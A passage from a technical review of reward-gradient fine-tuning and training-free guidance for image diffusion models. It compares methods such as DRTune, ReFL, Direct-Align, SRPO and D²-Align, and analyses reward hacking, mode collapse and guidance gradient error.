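| DRaFT-LV | 39.02 | 0.2477 | 9.615 | 0.3613 | 0.7648 | 0.0088 | 0.1024 |
| DRaFT-10 | 37.62 | 0.2456 | 8.317 | 0.3707 | 0.7250 | 0.0073 | 0.0050 |
| AlignProp | 34.04 | 0.2297 | 6.627 | 0.3580 | 0.7840 | 0.0097 | 0.9266 |
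| DRTune | 40.63 | 0.2492 | 10.360 | 0.3856 | 0.0551 | 0.0038 | 0.0001 |

The symmetry error is the difference between an image and its mirror image, divided by the spread of its pixel values. The compression error measures how much JPEG compression changes the image. In the last column, the prompts ask for books and the reward penalises any that a detector finds. HPS v2.1 scores here are on a scale 100 times larger than those quoted elsewhere.

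DRTune came first on all seven rewards, though its lead on PickScore is negligible. The other methods barely learned symmetry, with errors of 0.725 or more against DRTune's 0.055. Training early steps should help with symmetry, which is a property of the whole layout, but AlignProp also trains them and had the worst symmetry error. AlignProp is slow and has no stop-gradient, so it completed fewer updates in the two hours and its gradients were less stable.

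Comparing the two ReFL versions gives more direct evidence about early scoring. ReFL-20 beat ReFL-10 on every reward, although its estimates are blurrier on average. By the arithmetic above, it needs 40.5 calls per image instead of 45.5, so it can make about 12% more updates in the same time. It also trains at noisier steps, where ReFL's updates have more influence on the image. An equal-time test cannot separate these explanations, because its result depends on both the number of updates and the quality of each one.

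The same problem affects DRTune's lead, which could come from the stop-gradient, the spacing of the steps or the early stop. DRTune may not even have stopped early in this test. The first version of the paper states that DRTune ran all denoising steps "without early termination" in the comparison, which would mean it scored only finished images. The published version reports the same numbers but omits that phrase.

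DRaFT-LV's result is also puzzling. It did worse than ReFL-20 on all seven rewards, whereas the DRaFT paper reported that it learned about twice as fast as ReFL. The learning rates differed by a factor of ten, and each team used its own implementation of the other methods. Either difference could explain the reversal.

Later tests gave each method the same number of updates instead of the same time, and DRTune's lead over ReFL mostly disappeared. Liang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev and reached HPS v2.1 scores of 0.3852 with ReFL, 0.3859 with DRaFT-LV and 0.3882 with DRTune. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ReFL and DRTune were practically level and DRaFT-LV was well behind. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on three models. ReFL was slightly ahead of DRTune on two and clearly ahead on the third,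 FLUX.2-Klein-base, where it scored 0.4272 against 0.4122. Equal updates should favour DRTune if anything, since it trains several steps per update and ReFL trains only one. Both groups were promoting their own methods, but neither had a reason to favour ReFL over DRTune.

The benefit of training early steps is also less consistent than the symmetry result suggests. GenEval is a benchmark that checks whether images contain the right objects in the right places. When Liang and colleagues trained on prompts similar to GenEval's, DRTune scored highest of the three methods. When Wang and colleagues trained on general prompts, DRaFT-LV scored 68.3 on GenEval and DRTune scored 66.8.

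### How early training can stop

Wu and colleagues also varied how early DRTune may stop. The sampler picks its stopping point at random from the last m steps, and they tried values of m between 20% and 50% of the run, with samplers of 20 to 50 steps. The reward was highest when m was about 40%. At that setting, a 50-step sampler stops somewhere in its last 20 steps, after an average of 40.5 calls.

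Raising m to 50% saved another 2.5 calls per image but lowered the reward, so past a certain point the harm from stopping early outweighs the time saved. The cause may be blurrier estimates or less training for the last steps. The ablation's range starts at 20%, so it does not compare early stopping with finishing the image.

Wang and colleagues made that comparison on FLUX.1-dev with ReFL and DRTune. They kept the trained steps and the optimisation the same but gave the reward model the finished image instead of the one-step estimate. ReFL's HPS v2.1 score rose from 0.3930 to 0.3993 and DRTune's from 0.3920 to 0.4004, which made the gain over the untuned model 7% larger for ReFL and 9% larger for DRTune. Four other automatic scores also rose for both methods.

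These improvements are small and appear to come from single training runs, so any one of them could be chance, but all ten are in the same direction. Liang and colleagues also got better results with the finished image than with the estimate in their own method. However, finishing every image takes about 25% more calls, because ReFL's sampler here had 25 steps and stopped somewhere in the last 11, after an average of 20 calls. The test held the number of updates fixed, so it remains unclear which version would do better in the same amount of time.

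### Higher reward and better pictures

All of these comparisons use automatic scores, which reward hacking can inflate. The aesthetic predictor was trained on ratings of at most 10, yet DRTune's images averaged 10.36. Wu and colleagues warn that over-optimised images can have very high aesthetic scores despite poor visual quality. The DRaFT team saw its generators eventually collapse to very similar, high-scoring images. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) describes ReFL and DRaFT as more prone to overfitting than its own method, and compares model versions saved before image content had deteriorated much.

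Two reward models trained to predict human preference can also give different estimates of how much a generator has improved. Training DRaFT-1 on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.2875, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself, which raised it to 0.3467. Some of the gap between the two gains may reflect real differences in what the models measure, but some is probably specific to HPSv2 and of no use to a person looking at the pictures. The team's most effective remedy was to scale down the LoRA weights after training, which moves the generator part of the way back to the original.

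Wu and colleagues had people judge images from one DRTune model, a version of the larger generator Stable Diffusion XL tuned on HPS v2.1. People preferred its images to the original model's in 69% of comparisons over 400 prompts, and to those of the commercial generator Midjourney v5.2 in 37%. The win rate over the original was lowest for photographs, at 60%, possibly because of a bias in the reward model. The study did not include images from ReFL or DRaFT, so it doesn't show whether people would notice DRTune's lead of 1.2 points over ReFL-20 in the equal-time test.

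## Adding known noise so that early steps can be scored (Direct-Align)

ReFL trains only the last quarter of sampling, where its one-step estimates are fairly sharp, and DRaFT-LV trains only the last step. Liang and colleagues found that both methods changed the layouts of FLUX.1-dev's images very little. With their own method, LeapAlign, training at all noise levels gave better GenEval results than training only at noise levels below one half. But late training doesn't always score worse on GenEval. Wang and colleagues measured 68.3 for DRaFT-LV and 67.4 for LeapAlign.

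Using the one-step estimate at earlier steps is risky. *Smart-GRPO* (2025), which scores one-step estimates to choose noise for training, got no statistically significant gains with PickScore or CLIP similarity, and gives their poor calibration on noisy pictures as a likely reason. *iADD* (2026) made limited progress on 3D room layouts because the sizes and positions of objects often could not be recovered even halfway through sampling.

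*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train early steps while giving the reward model a sharp image. The method, Direct-Align, adds noise to a finished image and records what it added, so that it can later remove most of the noise exactly.

### Recovering the image

One update works as follows:

1. Generate an image x0 with the current model, without storing anything for backpropagation.
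2. Draw noise ε, keep a copy, and form the noisy state x_t = α_t x0 + σ_t ε.
3. Call the network once on x_t to get its noise estimate ε_θ.
4. Remove a small amount of noise, Δσ, with the network's estimate, and the rest with the recorded noise.
5. Score the recovered image and backpropagate through the reward model, the decoder and the single network call.

Direct-Align repeats steps 2 to 5 at several noise levels for the same image and adds up the gradients, with a discount that gives late steps less weight. The recovery formula in step 4 is

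x̃0 = [x_t − Δσ ε_θ(x_t, t) − (σ_t − Δσ) ε] / α_t

Substituting the expression for x_t gives

x̃0 = x0 + (Δσ/α_t)(ε − ε_θ) = (1 − w) x0 + w x̂0, with w = Δσ/σ_t

The recovered image is therefore a blend of the original image and the ordinary one-step estimate, where w is the estimate's share. Shen and colleagues show examples with Δσ = 0.075 and Δσ = 0.025. The table shows both cases for a state with 95% noise (σ_t = 0.95, α_t = 0.05), assuming the network's noise estimate is off by 0.02.

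| Δσ | Error in the scored image | Model's share w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (plain one-step estimate) | 0.38 | 100% |
| 0.075 | 0.03 | 7.9% |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

With Δσ = 0, the network's output would drop out of the formula, so the recovered image would be perfect at every noise level and training would do nothing. A sharp recovered image is therefore not evidence of a good prediction. Shen and colleagues report that their method recovers the coarse structure of an image in the first 5% of sampling and a result almost indistinguishable from the original by 25%, but most of this accuracy comes from the recorded noise.

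The gradient shrinks along with the error. In ReFL, the factor in front of the network's gradient is σ_t/α_t, which is 19 at this noise level. In Direct-Align, it is Δσ/α_t, which is 0.5 when Δσ = 0.025. A higher learning rate can make up for the smaller factor, so training doesn't have to be slower. But Direct-Align's factor still grows with the noise, from 0.05 at a noise level of 0.5 to 2.5 at 0.99. This may partly explain why Shen and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that training above 0.99 distorts the structure of images.

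### What the recovered score measures

In the toy world with two images, +1 and −1, the one-step estimate from the noisy state 0.354 is 0.462, whichever image the state came from. With a model share of 5%, Direct-Align recovers 0.97 if the original was +1 and −0.93 if it was −1. Under the reward r = x, the same noisy state therefore gets two nearly opposite scores, even though a sampler that adds no fresh noise always takes it to +1.

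A single recovered score thus describes an existing image, slightly altered by the model's prediction, not what the model would have made from the noisy state. Averaged over many images, however, it is a good measure of the expected final reward. With the reward x², the recovered scores at this state, weighted by how probable each original is, average 0.92, while the correct value is 1 and the plain early score is 0.21. Averaging works only if the originals come from the model itself, because otherwise they are not a fair sample of what could follow from the state.

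The gradient doesn't improve in the same way. The correct gradient under x² is zero, but the slope averages 0.92 at both the recovered images and the plain one-step estimate. Like ReFL, Direct-Align leaves out the Jacobian that would suppress changes leading away from real images. With a learned reward model, the recovered image should still give a better gradient because it is much closer to the model's training images.

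LeapAlign avoids the trade-off between a small error and a small share. It takes noisy states from the run that produced the image, gives the reward model that exact image, and computes the gradient as if one-step predictions had produced it. The score therefore applies to the image the model actually generated from those states. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included Direct-Align in their comparisons, so it is unclear which approach trains early steps better.

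Shen and colleagues noticed that Direct-Align behaves somewhat like supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given images. They then replaced the model's own images with real photographs, which made the results much more realistic. According to their code notes, fewer than 1,500 images are enough. This variant makes it especially clear that the score is not a forecast, since the model never produced the photographs. The reward's effect is also harder to isolate, because some of the added realism may come from imitation.

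### Subtracting the score for a second prompt

Direct-Align removes most of the blur but does not correct the reward model's biases. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed ones. A generator can exploit these biases even when the scored image is sharp.

Their remedy is a reward method called Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), which scores each image twice. Reward models built on CLIP turn the image and the prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compare them. SRPO adds a desired phrase to the prompt for one score, an unwanted phrase for the other, and subtracts:

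r = f(x)ᵀ(C1 − C2)

Here f(x) is the image's embedding, and C1 and C2 are the embeddings of two versions of the prompt, for example one with "Realistic photo" added and one with "CG Render" added. If the reward model adds 0.03 to the score of every glossy image whatever the prompt, the subtraction removes that bonus, but it does not remove a bias that depends on the prompt's wording. It probably also removes much of the reward for following the original prompt, since both versions contain it.

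The full method applies the two scores at different noise levels. Because Direct-Align recovers images using recorded noise, it can also use the network's estimate to add a little noise instead of removing it, and then recover the image from there. The estimate then has the opposite sign in the formula, which turns the reward into a penalty. SRPO uses this inverted step for the unwanted phrase. Subtracting the two scores directly gave slightly less realism and texture but remained competitive.

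For a reward model that takes no prompt, such as an aesthetic predictor, SRPO subtracts the score of a slightly noised copy of the image. Shen and colleagues concede that the noised copies' scores may be inaccurate, but found that subtracting them still reduced reward hacking. When the reward model does take a prompt, control depends on using words the model learned in training. "Painting", the most frequent word in its training prompts, worked best, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artefacts.

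### Ten minutes of training

Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. Tuning with SRPO took 10 minutes on 32 H20 GPUs. Ten trained annotators and three experts judged images for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt. The percentages below are the shares of "Excellent" ratings. An image earned that rating overall only if it was excellent in every respect.

| Method | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall | GPU hours |
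|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

DanceGRPO is a reinforcement learning method. It generates a group of finished images for a prompt and makes the steps that produced the better ones more likely, without needing the reward's gradient.

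Direct-Align with the ordinary reward did worse than the untuned model on all three human ratings, although its automatic scores rose. Scoring the early steps was therefore not enough to produce pictures that people preferred. The large improvement came with SRPO's reward, while the ordinary HPSv2.1 score did not rise. This fits the idea that SRPO optimises something else.

The comparison favours SRPO. SRPO used phrases to steer its images towards realism, and annotators rating realism were told to mark images down for oily surfaces, oversaturated colours and overly simple textures. The other methods used no such phrases. Shen and colleagues also did not test ReFL or DRaFT-LV with SRPO's reward, which would show how much training on the early steps contributes. They do report that leaving out those steps reduced realism and increased oversaturation and artefacts. Their ReFL baseline was also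 weak. It raised the HPSv2.1 score by only 0.009, whereas Wang and colleagues' version raised it by 0.091 on the same generator.

Another test compared three models trained with Direct-Align on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, on all of them, or on the least noisy quarter (the late steps). Training used PickScore, without the discount on late steps. Annotators compared the models' images for 200 prompts and marked the worst image as hacked if it looked too smooth, too saturated or lacking in detail. The model trained only on late steps had by far the highest hacking rate, and the one trained on all steps still had a considerable rate.

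All three models learned from sharp recovered images, so blurry estimates cannot explain the difference. Late steps determine texture and colour, which PickScore's bias toward smooth images degrades. Restricting training to late steps, as ReFL does, therefore avoids blur but leaves the model open to this kind of reward hacking, which scoring finished images would not prevent.

### Preference mode collapse

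A generator can also settle on a narrow range of high-scoring images, such as near-identical faces or overexposed scenes. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. To measure it, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts for particular faces, art styles, layouts and tones.

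Their remedy, D²-Align, corrects the reward in two stages. In the first, the generator stays frozen while training learns a vector b in the reward model's text embedding space. Adding b to the prompt's embedding gives e₊ and subtracting it gives e₋, both rescaled to unit length. The corrected embedding goes from e₋ past e₊:

ẽ = e₋ + 1.5 (e₊ − e₋)

D²-Align learns its direction, while SRPO specifies one with words. The first stage of D²-Align searches for the vector b that gives the highest scores to images the untuned generator already makes. The second stage holds b fixed and trains the generator on the corrected reward. It is not obvious why raising the scores of those images should remove a bias. One possibility is that the corrected reward leaves the generator less to gain by moving away from them.

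Both stages reuse recorded noise. The algorithm takes one ordinary sampling step with the model's estimate, then uses the recorded noise to remove the noise that remains. It divides by the α of the less noisy state, which makes the model's share larger than in Shen and colleagues' formula. For a step from 95% to 92.5% noise, the share is 35% instead of 2.6%.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Flow-GRPO is another reinforcement learning method that scores finished images. The last row is DanceGRPO with D²-Align's corrected reward in place of the original.

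| Method | HPSv2.1 score | Face similarity ↓ | Style coverage ↑ | Layout spread ↑ | Tonal spread ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
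| DanceGRPO, corrected reward | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

The two methods that score only finished images lost the most diversity, so diversity can collapse without early scoring. SRPO, which trains early steps, was more diverse than the untuned model on every measure except tone. Training time complicates the comparison, because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO ran for 300 steps and the other two methods for 20. The run in the last row is better evidence about the cause, because it used DanceGRPO's training procedure and changed only the reward. Diversity recovered to at least the untuned model's level on all four measures. But the ordinary HPSv2.1 score also fell from 0.361 to 0.319, so part of the recovery may come from weaker pressure toward the original reward.

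People also saw the loss. When twenty evaluators chose which model best showed the requested variety of tones, they picked D²-Align in 33.7% of cases, the untuned model in 26.7%, DanceGRPO in 10.3% and Flow-GRPO in 7.7%.

Biased reward models may not be the only cause of collapse. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) traces it to the training objective, which repeatedly favours the better of the model's own samples and so concentrates on one high-scoring kind of image. The pictures become alike even though the noise schedule keeps the sampler's randomness constant. This argument applies equally to finished images. Another remedy is to reward diversity directly. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that one such method, DiverseGRPO, raised semantic diversity by 13% to 18% at the same quality. Such methods are meant to prevent collapse, and *ReNFT* (2026)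 points out that repairing a model that has already collapsed is a separate problem.

### Leaving the early steps to the untuned model

ReFL collapses too. *ImageReFL* reports that as Stable Diffusion 1.5's HPSv2.1 score rises under ReFL, the model produces similar faces and the same spots of light in the background. The simplest countermeasure tested there is to run the early steps, which settle composition and pose, with the original model and the rest with the ReFL model. This needs no new training.

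When the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 ran 10 of the 40 steps, diversity among images for the same prompt, measured as the average distance between their features, rose from 0.172 to 0.220. The HPSv2.1 score fell only from 37.8 to 36.8, on a scale of 100. Much of the diversity loss therefore occurred in the early steps, which ReFL changes only through the shared weights.

The ImageReFL training method makes the late steps contribute more. It adds noise to a real image, lets the model denoise it over several steps, scores the result and backpropagates through the final step. Unlike Direct-Align, it does not use the recorded noise to recover the image, so the score reflects what the model produced from the noisy image. Every fourth update is an ordinary ReFL update, and the usual noise-prediction loss limits overfitting. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the tuned model then needed only the last 10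 of 40 steps to reach an HPSv2.1 score of 37.0, with the same diversity of 0.220.

Twenty participants compared ImageReFL with ReFL in four settings, using two generators and two reward models. ImageReFL won 69% to 77% of the comparisons on diversity. On attractiveness, it won 69% to 73% in three settings but only 46% with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and HPSv2.1. The method has to keep two sets of weights available during generation, which is a burden with large models. The late steps still follow the reward model, so its errors can put artefacts into the pictures.

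## Steering sampling with a model trained on clean images (training-free guidance)

ReFL, DRaFT and Direct-Align change the generator's weights. Guidance keeps the weights fixed and nudges the noisy state toward a higher score at each step. A user can choose a different scorer for each image, but guidance makes each image slower to generate and has to be repeated for the next one.

### Where the expectation goes

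Suppose the aim is a picture of class y. Bayes' rule splits the direction the sampler should follow into two parts:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The generator supplies the first part. The second is the direction in which the noisy state becomes more likely to end as y. Classifier guidance gets it from a separate classifier f_ψ, which developers train on images at all noise levels:

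g = −∇ ℓ(f_ψ(x_t, t), y)

Here ℓ is a loss that is low when the classifier recognises y. Each new kind of label needs a new noise-trained classifier. Training-free guidance avoids this by taking an ordinary network f, trained on clean images, and applying it to x̂0. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind Direct-Align, analyse this shortcut in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*. They compare it with the exact gradient:

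exact: ∇ log E[exp(−ℓ(f(x0), y)) | x_t]

training-free: ∇ log exp(−ℓ(f(E[x0 | x_t]), y)) = −∇ ℓ(f(x̂0), y)

The expectation has moved inside the loss, just as it moves inside the reward when the early score r(x̂0) replaces the expected final reward. With a reward model, λr replaces −ℓ, where λ sets the guidance strength.

Part of the resulting error is the Jensen gap, but the exponential adds another error, even when the reward is linear. In the world with two images, +1 and −1, let r = x and λ = 1. The exact gradient is 0.63 at the state 0.354, which will probably end at +1, and 1.31 at −0.354, which will probably end at −1. Exact guidance therefore pushes harder when the sample is heading for the worse image, whereas the training-free gradient is 1.11 at both states.

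*RadAG* (2026) points out that when a reward model guides sampling, the computationally demanding backward pass at every step runs through the reward model and the decoder as well as the generator. Goyal and colleagues tested three training-free methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LAION aesthetic predictor. The average aesthetic score rose by 15% to 27%, while a measure of how well the images matched their prompts fell by 1% to 3%.

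### Why the loss falls late

Shen and colleagues treat guidance as an optimisation problem. Each step combines a gradient move, which lowers the loss, with a denoising move, which may raise it. At high noise, the denoising move changes the predicted image so much that it can cancel the reduction from the gradient move, and the loss goes up and down. Later, denoising changes only small details, so the reductions add up. Shen and colleagues prove that the loss then shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, provided the denoising move raises it by less than the gradient move lowers it.

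The guarantee relies heavily on that condition, which is assumed. The guaranteed reduction also depends on how much the possible finished images vary in the direction where they vary least. Real images hardly vary in many directions, so the guarantee may be nearly useless for them.

The measured loss nevertheless behaved as the analysis predicts. The team used ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on clean photographs, to steer a generator toward the class "indigo bird", and compared the loss with the classifier's loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. They show one run that produced the right bird and one that failed. The loss oscillated early and then dropped quickly, reaching the level of the real photographs even in the failed run.

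Adversarial gradients explain this result. Tiny pixel changes can drastically alter the output of most image classifiers while barely changing how the picture looks to a person. The gradient gives the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the loss does not reward changes for looking like a bird. Two runs show that this can happen but are too few to estimate how often.

Unlike ReFL, training-free guidance in this form includes the Jacobian J, which should filter out patterns that no real image contains. The failed run suggests this filter is too weak in practice, perhaps because the denoiser is imperfect or because the classifier also reacts to irrelevant details that occur in real images.

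In another test, the team left out the diffusion model, started from random backgrounds and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps. The noise-trained classifier's gradient produced images that resembled a rooster or a goldfinch, depending on the target, while the gradient from ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

### Smooth and rough classifiers

Training on noisy images helps because it makes a classifier smoother. At a given noise level, the classifier in effect learns an average over many noisy copies of each picture. Two nearby pictures have almost the same set of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much, even if the original loss changes sharply between them. Shen and colleagues prove that if a loss never exceeds C, its average over Gaussian noise of size σ_t has a slope of at most 0.8 C/σ_t. For C = 1, the limit is 0.8 at σ_t = 1 and 8 at σ_t = 0.1. A network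 trained only on clean images has no such limit. The bound applies to the exact average, which a trained classifier only approximates.

A rougher classifier also needs more sampling steps. The sampler computes a direction once per step and follows it until the next, so if the right direction changes quickly, the computed one is wrong for much of the step. The proved error bound is proportional to (1 + L)h, where h is the largest step size and L is how fast the combined direction of denoiser and guidance can change. When L is large, a tenfold increase in L requires about ten times as many steps to keep the same bound. The actual error may be well below the bound, so a rough classifier doesn't always need that many steps.

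Even a very accurate classifier trained on noisy images can have bad gradients. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) prove this in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* by adding ripples to the true class probabilities:

p̂(y | x) = p(y | x) · [1 + sin(n x₁)/n]

Here x₁ is one coordinate of the input. As n grows, the ripples become too small to matter for classification, but they also get closer together, so their slopes stay equally steep. In a simulation with 50 dimensions, raising n from 10 to 1,000 reduced the error in the probabilities, measured as a KL divergence, from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With ripples of height 1/√n, the gradient error rose from about 4 to 300 even as the probabilities improved.

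Sahu and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities, a KL divergence of ε² limits the squared gradient error to roughly d·ε in d dimensions. Reducing the divergence a hundredfold therefore lowers this limit only tenfold, and they show that no better rate is possible in general. They note that typical deep classifiers may not meet all the smoothness conditions.

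### Random augmentation and adaptive steps

Shen and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. To counter adversarial gradients, they shift, resize, recolour or partly cover x̂0 to make several altered versions, then average the gradients. A pixel pattern that fools the classifier in one position will often fail after a shift, but a bird will still be recognisable. Adding Gaussian noise would also smooth the loss, but images have so many pixels that a good average would need impractically many noisy copies. With ten altered versions, a sampling step took 0.571 seconds instead of 0.541. The increase is small because only the classifier, which is much smaller than the generator, has to process all ten.

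To speed up convergence, they adapt the Polyak step size, a rule from optimisation theory:

x_{t−1} ← x_{t−1} − η · (‖ε_θ‖ / ‖g‖²) · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss and η is a constant. The length of the move is proportional to 1/‖g‖, so the sampler takes larger steps where the loss is flat. The numerator in the original rule is the difference between the current loss and its minimum, and this version replaces it with ‖ε_θ‖. In one example, the generator mostly made faces looking right, and the user wanted them to look left. FreeDoM, an earlier training-free method, failed to turn them within 50 steps but succeeded with the new step size.

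The table compares FreeDoM with and without the two remedies on 1,000 face images per task. Distance measures how far an image is from the requested condition. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower values are better for both metrics.

| Condition | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, with remedies | FID, FreeDoM | FID, with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
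| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

The distances come from the same kinds of network that guided the images, so adversarial changes could lower them too. The FID results are more convincing, although 1,000 images is a small sample for that measure. In a test with text prompts on a general image generator, the team guided sampling with one CLIP model and evaluated the images with a larger one, whose score rose from 25.9 to 27.7.

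These tests combined both remedies, so they don't show how much each contributed. A test on human motion isolates the effect of the step size, because its guidance was a simple distance formula that needed no augmentation. The squared distance between the figure's final position and its target fell from 1.64 to 0.43 for walking and from 34.95 to 2.93 for jogging.

Shen and colleagues concede that adversarial gradients can't be eliminated without additional training. Smoothing can also help when the generator itself is trained. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a smoothed reward model reduced reward hacking in DRaFT-LV.

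### Accurate labels, unstable gradients

In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the problem x̂0 solves. They trained two small classifiers, one on clean images and one on noisy images, to predict whether a celebrity portrait was labelled "female". They then added noise to validation images and measured accuracy and how much the gradient changed between neighbouring noise levels, relative to the change in the image.

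| Classifier and input | Accuracy on noisy images | Gradient stability |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained, raw noisy image | Falls to chance within the first quarter of the noise steps | Poor |
| Clean-trained, x̂0 | High | Much better, but below the noise-trained classifier |
| Noise-trained, raw noisy image | High | Good |

A classifier can therefore label x̂0 correctly and still give unstable guidance. Using x̂0 also takes much more memory, because it requires a backward pass through the diffusion model. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that an ordinary classifier may become almost certain of the class while the image is still incomplete, which makes the gradient vanish before the details have formed.

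Vaeth and colleagues stabilise the guidance with a moving average that keeps 99% of the previous value and adds 1% of the new gradient. Averaging necessarily makes neighbouring gradients more alike, so the improvement in measured stability is weak evidence by itself. The generated images are better evidence, as their FID against real images of the target class fell to 13.9, lower than with the noise-trained classifier. In a simpler test with pictures of sports balls, the classifier recognised 91% of the generated images as baseballs, up from 30% without guidance, and the target-class FID fell from 155.2 to 18.5.

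Guidance produced no usable images when the clean-trained classifier was applied to raw noisy images without stabilisation. Most of the improvement came from using the predicted clean image x̂0 and the moving average, without retraining the classifier. But the labels in these tests were easy to recognise and the images were small, so the results may not carry over to a reward model that judges fine detail.

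### Predicting noise, velocity or the image

The accuracy of x̂0 also depends on what the generator's network predicts. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares networks that predict the noise, the velocity or the clean image. If the network's prediction is off by δ, the flow-matching formulas give the exact error in x̂0. In the table, t is the noise level.

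| Network predicts | Error in x̂0 | Multiplier at t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | δ · t/(1 − t) | 19 |
| Velocity | δ · t | 0.95 |
| Image | δ | 1 |

Lee and Lee also prove bounds on the size of the guidance gradient. For noise prediction, the bound grows without limit as t approaches 1. For the other two, it stays finite, provided the network's own output doesn't change too abruptly with its input.

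These formulas alone don't determine which option is best, because the prediction error δ differs between them. At 95% noise, a network can estimate the noise well by nearly copying its input, so the large multiplier applies to a small error. If only the multipliers mattered, velocity prediction would beat image prediction. Lee and Lee argue that image prediction has much smaller errors because real images vary in far fewer directions than noise does. Their scaling argument has experimental support but isn't a proof.

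In their cleanest experiment, they trained three small networks that differed only in the prediction target. The data were points near two crossed lines, placed in a space of up to 512 dimensions. They steered the samples with a classifier's gradient. In 512 dimensions, with image prediction, 93.3% of the samples ended up close to one of the lines, compared with 21.5% with velocity prediction and 0.5% with noise prediction.

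Lee and Lee then tested large image generators on 143 bird species, using one classifier for guidance and another for evaluation. Because a classifier can label an image as the right species even when it doesn't look like the bird, they also measured FID against real bird photographs. At a guidance strength where about 26.6% of the images were classified as the right species, FID was 32.9 for JiT-H (which predicts images), 34.7 for SiT (which predicts velocities) and 38.1 for DiT (which predicts noise). With stronger guidance, DiT reached a higher accuracy than JiT-H (29.6% against 26.0%), but its images often repeated the same poses and dark backgrounds.

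JiT-H is larger than the other two and works on pixels instead of latents, so its lead may have causes other than its prediction target. SiT and DiT share an architecture and latent space, so the 3.4-point difference between them is better evidence that the prediction target matters.

### Averaging over several next steps

Monte Carlo guidance, which Ren and colleagues used in their handwriting experiment, averages the early scores of M possible next states before taking the gradient. Earlier work added Gaussian noise to x̂0. Shen and colleagues object that this gives noisy versions of one blurry image, which are unlikely to resemble the sharp images that could follow. Using the sampler's own next states avoids this problem.

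The proof that Monte Carlo guidance has a lower error bound uses the law of total covariance. This law splits the variance of the finished image given the current state into the average variance that remains after the next step and the variance between the estimates from different next states. Averaging over next states removes the second part from the bound on the Jensen gap. The proof assumes that the denoiser becomes more accurate as noise decreases and that M is large enough to make sampling error negligible.

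On image restoration tasks, the method with one sample (M = 1) gave about the same trade-off between quality and fidelity as the DSG baseline. The benefit became clear at M = 3 and then levelled off, which suggests the gain comes from averaging, not merely from scoring a slightly less noisy state. The method lowered FID from 23.63 to 19.25 for filling in missing parts of an image, but only from 34.28 to 33.06 for increasing its resolution. In a test on designing molecules with six chosen properties, M = 3 reduced the errors by 1% to 8%. Sampling slowed from 4.8 steps per second with ordinary guidance to 2.5 with M = 1 and 1.7 with M = 3.

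Better averaging of scores doesn't remove the error from the exponential, and a generator can over-optimise even a simple reward with a perfect denoiser. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) studies a case where the finished images follow a Gaussian distribution and the reward is −‖x − a‖², which is highest at a target point a. Here the Jensen gap is the same for every noisy state, so the early score has the same gradient as the expected final reward. If λ times the variance of the images is 1, exact guidance moves their mean two thirds of the way to a and leaves a third of their variance, but guidance along the gradient of the expected reward overshoots a by 8% and leaves 14% of the variance.

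To estimate the exact gradient, one can sample k finished images, average the exponentials of their rewards and take the logarithm. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that k samples can shift the outcome from the one-sample result by at most a constant times √(log k). Doubling this limit from its value at 8 samples would take 4,096. They propose weakening the guidance at high noise instead:

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ v_t)

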